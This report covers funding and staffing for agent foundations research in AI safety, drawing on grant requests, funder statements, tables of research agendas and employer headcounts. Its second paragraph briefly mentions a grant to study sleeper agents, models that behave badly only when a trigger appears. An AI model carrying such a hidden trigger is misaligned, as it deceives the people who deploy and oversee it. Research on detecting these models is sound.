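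*Independent research, full-time on the Agentic Systems Framework (ASF)* (Manifund, 2026) is a request for three months' funding from a researcher who had worked without an employer in AI since August 2025. By May 2026 the researcher had four papers under review at academic venues and a pending application for a fellowship at Anthropic, and wanted the money to cover the wait. Barbush (2026) had spent 18 months studying how language-model agents settle into different roles, and applied to the Long-Term Future Fund on 12 April 2026. The fund closed later that year. Neither project is clearly agent foundations, but both researchers had to do the work before anyone would pay for it, as a new theorist would.

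A newcomer to experimental research had an easier time finding money. According to their personal website, mshahoyi moved into AI research in July 2024, just as Demski was losing his job. By October 2025, 15 months later, they had a grant from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, to study sleeper agents, which are models that behave badly only when something triggers them. They got a place in the MATS training programme in January 2026. This is one person's record, and probably a talented person's, so it may not be typical.

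Some theorists stopped doing theory. Demski wrote in the Manifund request that everyone else he knew of who had worked on tiling had moved on to other things, apart from students he was about to teach. Matt MacDermott has since gone into grantmaking and Alexander Turner into experiments, though not necessarily because of money. MacDermott may have preferred grantmaking, and Turner may have come to think that experiments would teach him more.

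### Why grantmakers turn down conceptual work

Researchers who are refused money rarely learn why. Open Philanthropy has written that it declines the vast majority of the opportunities it sees, for many reasons, and that people can't infer the reason from the refusal alone. So Demski's failure to get money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't prove that its evaluators disliked tiling. They may have liked it but preferred to spend the money elsewhere.

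Funders' general explanations are more informative. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual work because it found such work hard to judge and hard to make progress on. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, wrote that a shortage of staff had limited grantmaking across technical safety. Favaloro added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was also somewhat surprised by how few were excellent and ready to start.

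A shortage of good applicants doesn't easily explain Demski's case. He had worked on AI safety full-time for seven years, written 19 papers (12 of them peer-reviewed) and become one of the most highly rated authors on LessWrong. He needed little more than a salary to start, yet he spent half a year looking for a donor. Favaloro wasn't writing about agent foundations in particular, and Demski doesn't mention applying to Open Philanthropy, so the two accounts don't strictly conflict. But a funder that looks for projects ready to start will tend to find organisations with a plan and a budget, and may overlook one person who wants to spend a year thinking.

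Wentworth argues that funders and researchers have let the difficulty of judging theory steer them to the wrong problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* compares most AI safety researchers to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth says the field rewards people for working on easy problems, even when they aren't the ones humanity's survival is likely to depend on.

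Wentworth's argument explains well why experiments attract so much money, but it gives a grantmaker much less help with the next application. A theorist may be looking in the right place or may just be lost, and the grantmaker can't tell which. Funders who accept the argument therefore still need people who can assess theory, or must trust a few researchers with a good record, which benefits Wentworth but doesn't do much for a newcomer.

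Researchers largely accept that the work is slow. Demski told potential donors that progress on tiling had been slow and would probably remain so, and that research this abstract often takes decades to find a use. He also thought it plausible that superintelligence would arrive before then. Altair reported that the Dovetail fellows had published no papers because they had no substantial results yet. Altair also admitted to having produced no result in three years of research, and attributed this partly to the subject and partly to a lack of skill. These admissions would make a cautious funder more hesitant.

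Researchers have a better answer on whether slow work is worth funding. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo observes that anyone can loosely discuss what it means for an AI to have goals, but nobody can settle the question while the terms are so vague. On this view, the years spent on definitions make an answer possible. That's persuasive if the definitions end up describing real AI systems, but a funder can't know in advance whether they will.

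However, a donor can fund research without being confident that it will work. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 grant from a regrantor who thought some of the basic research it supported was unlikely to succeed. The regrantor funded it anyway because the research might be critical if alignment proves unusually hard, or if very capable AI takes longer to arrive than expected. This is a reason for a large funder to spend a small share of its money on theory, even if it shares every doubt about individual projects.

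### Who writes about money, and who doesn't

Most of the researchers quoted here were asking for donations when they wrote, so they had a reason to describe their need clearly and their work favourably. People with secure salaries have much less reason to write about money, and people who leave the field often stop posting.

Researchers' public updates can make funding look more fully recovered than it is, because the people who publish them are mainly the ones who stayed. Suppose a hypothetical ten theorists lose their stipends. Two soon find steady jobs, three keep raising money, and five leave the field. If only the three fundraisers write about it, readers at first see just three people in difficulty. If all three have funding two years later, their updates would suggest a full recovery, even though half of the original group has left. Following these accounts over time doesn't remove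 the bias. Even Demski wrote his 2026 update mainly because Manifund nudged him.

Savings probably influenced who stayed. Demski could spend half a year looking for money, and Altair could pay a researcher before a grant arrived. Someone with children and no savings might have taken the first job on offer, and grant lists would show only that their name stopped appearing.

These accounts are most useful for showing delays. A list of grants dated by transfer would put Demski's $100,000 in mid-2025, a year after he lost his salary, although he had been promised the money by the previous December and had worked throughout. He also secured his 2026 funding during 2025, so a year without a new grant in his name is not necessarily a year without pay.

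These accounts are less useful for showing whether researchers changed topics to please funders. AFFINE's organisers believe this happens to newcomers, and their participants' behaviour makes it plausible, but no theorist in these accounts admits to doing it. Demski expected to spend at least 30 percent of his time applying his ideas to language models, which many funders would have liked, but he had his own reasons for being interested in them. He also told donors that he might switch to another safety problem if he changed his mind about priorities, a freedom few institutional funders would have given him.

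## Counts of people and groups in the field

The agent foundations workforce has been more stable than its funding. Most of the researchers who worked on agent foundations in late 2024 were still doing so a year later. The field's share of technical AI safety probably still fell, because the rest of AI safety was growing quickly.

### Three yearly lists

Arb Research, a small research group, has published three reviews of technical AI safety. The reviews sort the work into research agendas and name some of the people on each. Where possible, they also give the funders and a rough number of full-time equivalents, which counts two half-time researchers as one. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* came out in November 2023, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* in December 2024, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* in December 2025. A 2026 edition does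 not appear to be out yet. After the 2025 review, one of the compilers said they were considering updating it in real time instead of annually.

The first edition included any agenda that the main author had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on, and the author expected it to contain more than ten errors. According to the funding request *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* (2024), the compilers did that edition unpaid and checked it with a couple of dozen researchers. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025, when they also used software to collect over 3,000 links and asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew. A commenter from AE Studio still pointed out errors in the entry on that group, which gave invented titles to three real pieces of work and cited a critique that doesn't seem to exist.

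More searching also finds more people. The 2025 review has about 800 links, compared with 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Arb Research thinks the field is growing by around 20 percent a year, or 44 percent over two years, so most of the fourfold increase must come from more thorough searching. A new name in a later edition is therefore weak evidence that someone new has joined the field.

### Agendas that came and went

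The table covers agendas that belong in the narrow count or nearly do. Each cell gives the estimated full-time equivalents, then the funders. SFF is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and LTFF is the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of EA Funds.

| Agenda and some of its people | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy) | 2; MIRI, MATS, Effective Ventures, Lightspeed | 3; EA Funds, SFF, ARIA | 3; SFF, ARIA, AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving |
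| Fully formal goals (Leake) | 3; SFF | 1–10; SFF | Not listed |
| Natural abstractions (Wentworth) | 2; no funder given | 1–10; EA Funds | 1–10; no funder given |
| Causal models of agents (Everitt) | 4–8; DeepMind | 1–10; EA Funds, Manifund, DeepMind | Not listed |
| Agents made up of agents (Kulveit) | 4; SFF | 1–10; SFF | Moved to multi-agent theory |
| Power-seeking and accepting correction (Cohen) | 3; DeepMind | 1–10; no funder given | 1–10; no funder given |
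| Idealised pursuit of goals (Hebbar) | 2; Lightspeed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Defining disempowerment (Fornasiere, Greiner) | 2; Manifund | Not listed | Not listed |
| Self-fulfilling predictions (Hudson) | 1; Manifund | Not listed | Not listed |
| Boundaries between agents and the world (Lakin) | 1; private donor, Foresight | 0.5; no funder given | Not listed |
| Measuring optimisation (Altair, later Flint) | No estimate; LTFF, OpenAI | 1–10; Center on Long-Term Risk, EA Funds | Not listed |
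| Dovetail (Altair) | Not listed | 2; LTFF | Merged into "agent foundations" |
| "Agent foundations" (Demski, Altair, Eisenstat) | Not listed | MIRI's team listed as inactive | No estimate; no funder given |
| Tiling agents (Demski) | Not listed | Not listed | 1–10; no funder given |
| Other work on accepting correction (Gillen) | Not listed | Not listed | 1–10; no funder given |

The column totals are of little use. Excluding "agent foundations", they come to 24 to 28 people in 2023, 11.5 to 65.5 in 2024, and 7 to 43 in 2025. After the first edition, Arb Research mostly replaced single guesses with the range "1–10". Dovetail had that range too until Alex Altair commented that the right figure was 2, averaged over the year. Some people also appear twice. John Wentworth and David Lorell are listed under both natural abstractions and power-seeking, and Abram Demski is listed under both "agent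 foundations" and tiling.

The names are more useful than the estimates. In 2024 the reviewers named 13 people under the learning-theoretic agenda, formal goals, natural abstractions and Dovetail. Eleven of them appear in 2025 under the same agendas or under "agent foundations". The other two are Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson of Orthogonal, but Persson is still in the field as one of AFFINE's organisers. Four names are new in 2025, bringing the total to 15, but one of them, Demski, had been doing this work for years.

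The lists of names also have gaps. Cole Wyeth isn't among the eight people named under "agent foundations" in 2025, despite writing or co-writing at least four of the ten outputs listed there. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Wyeth's doctorate.

A much larger gap in the reviews is MIRI's team, which has no entry in 2023 although it was probably the field's biggest employer at the time. The 2024 review lists the team only in its "graveyard", with a note that some members were continuing elsewhere. The reviews' totals therefore do not show the loss of the team when MIRI ended it. The reviews did not count Demski until he had lost his MIRI salary and was living on grants and donations.

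The smallest projects seem to have ended soonest. Three of the 2023 agendas, with about five people between them, relied on grants from Lightspeed or Manifund totalling $362,700. None has an entry a year later. This would be expected if people on a single grant in 2023 had trouble getting a second, but the researchers may instead have found jobs or moved to other subjects.

One of the three also helps classify Lightspeed's grant for "Hebbar Cognition Theory", which was hard to place. Arb Research lists the work under understanding agency, describing it as a search for insights into idealised goal-directed thinking, which sounds like agent foundations. Counting the grant raises the field's share of Jaan Tallinn's grants in late 2023, under the narrow definition, from 4.6 to 6.0 percent. The share in 2025 was 4.9 percent, so that year looks a little less like a full recovery.

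### Absolute numbers and share

An employer-by-employer tally from September 2025 puts technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. Its compiler found around 70 organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety.

Growth was probably slower than that doubling suggests. The 2025 tally has one staff figure per organisation. If each organisation had that many staff in every year it existed, the field had about 400 people in 2022, not 300, and grew by about half in three years. Some of the individual figures are also doubtful. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at 18, not the 10 listed in the tally.

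The tally labels four organisations as agent foundations: MIRI until 2024 (10 people), Dovetail (5), Vanessa Kosoy's group CORAL (2) and, from 2023, Orthogonal (1). That makes 17 people in 2022 and 8 in 2025. But the tally counts people by employer, so it omits anyone who becomes independent, and at least some of MIRI's former researchers continued their research. The totals depend just as much on how groups are classified. Timaeus (8 people), which uses singular learning theory, and Simplex (2), which uses computational mechanics, are listed under interpretability but could reasonably go under theory.

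| What the count includes | 2022 | 2025 | Share in 2022 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four agent foundations organisations | 17 | 8 | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Also Timaeus and Simplex | 17 | 18 | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Also all ten MIRI researchers, as independents, but not Timaeus or Simplex | 17 | 18 | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| All of these | 17 | 28 | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Neither Timaeus nor Simplex existed in 2022, so including them changes only the 2025 figure. It turns a loss of more than half the field's people into slight growth. The field's share still falls unless one also assumes that all ten people at MIRI kept working on agent foundations full-time, and some probably didn't. Timaeus and Simplex also belong only in the broad count. The most defensible reading is that the number of people in agent foundations stayed level or fell somewhat between 2022 and 2025, and that their share fell clearly.

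The reviews have the same problem with singular learning theory. In 2023 the entry covered only Timaeus, with 10 people. By 2025 it had become "learning dynamics and developmental interpretability", with 10 to 50 people and papers from many other groups. Counting that whole entry as theory would show rapid growth, but much of it would come from the wider heading.

### The reviews as a check on grants

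The reviews' funding columns are a poor check, partly because some of the figures match the funders' own lists. In 2024 Arb Research listed $74,000 for Simplex and $60,000 for Dovetail, which are the grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

The apparent 87 percent cut in funding for Leake's agenda probably comes from a misleading comparison. The 2023 figure is "$438,000+", and the 2024 review gives $55,000 for 2023 and 2024 together. The two figures add up to $493,000, exactly what Lightspeed recommended for Orthogonal in 2023, so the $55,000 is probably the remainder of the same grant.

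By 2025 Arb Research had stopped collecting public funding figures. It names no funder for seven of the nine theory agendas it lists, but that doesn't mean they were unfunded. Wentworth and Sam Eisenstat, who both work on natural abstractions, had large grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year.

The 2025 review's entry for Kosoy's agenda includes Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute among its funders, which the grant lists don't show. If that's right, two of the largest funders of alignment research had paid for some agent foundations work by the end of 2025, though neither had asked for it by name. Kosoy is among those thanked for helping with the review, which makes a mistake less likely. However, Kosoy's own list of CORAL's funders for one year includes neither, and the review gives no amounts. Only three people work on the agenda, so the sums are unlikely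 to have been large.

### Where independent researchers drop out

Independent researchers are the hardest group to count, because the reviews don't record who employs the people they name and the employer tally includes hardly anyone without an organisation. Some people appear in neither. For example, a commenter on the 2024 review described working on foundational game theory and being "funded by no one", and asked to be added.

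Unpaid and part-time work also makes researchers harder to count. Five people are listed under Dovetail in 2024, but Altair estimated that they were equivalent to two full-time researchers. By February 2025, Altair's grant had paid the fellows for only about half a year of one person's full-time work. If Altair was one of the two, the others must have done much of their work unpaid or with money from Altair personally or someone else.

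Event attendance, by contrast, overstates how many people work in the field. AFFINE's first seminar, which lasted a month, had thirty participants, nearly four times the number of people at the agent foundations organisations in the 2025 tally. That is good evidence that newcomers want to do this research, but it doesn't show that they have jobs doing it.

The number of names can also stay steady while people's incomes change a lot. Demski counts as one person whether he has a salary or lives on donations. The eleven researchers who appear in both 2024 and 2025 could all have taken pay cuts without changing either count. A yearly survey of who pays each person, how much, and for how many more months would show these changes.

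Headcounts also lag behind grants. The latest review covers work up to 30 November 2025. Applications to the Alignment Project closed only in September 2025, so the project had little time to pay anyone before then, and Resolution didn't exist yet. The review's headcount therefore reflects older, smaller grants.

Resolution's agent foundations team will raise the next employer count by five. Judging by the reviews, very little of this appears to be growth in the number of researchers. The 2025 edition lists Jeremy Gillen, Demski and Eisenstat under theory, and includes a paper by Scott Garrabrant among the outputs on natural abstractions. The two earlier editions list the fifth member, Kaarel Hänni, under interpretability, so at most one of the five is new to agent foundations. The number of researchers will grow only if the team hires the interns and junior staff Gillen has planned for,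 or if other funders support people who aren't yet on any list.
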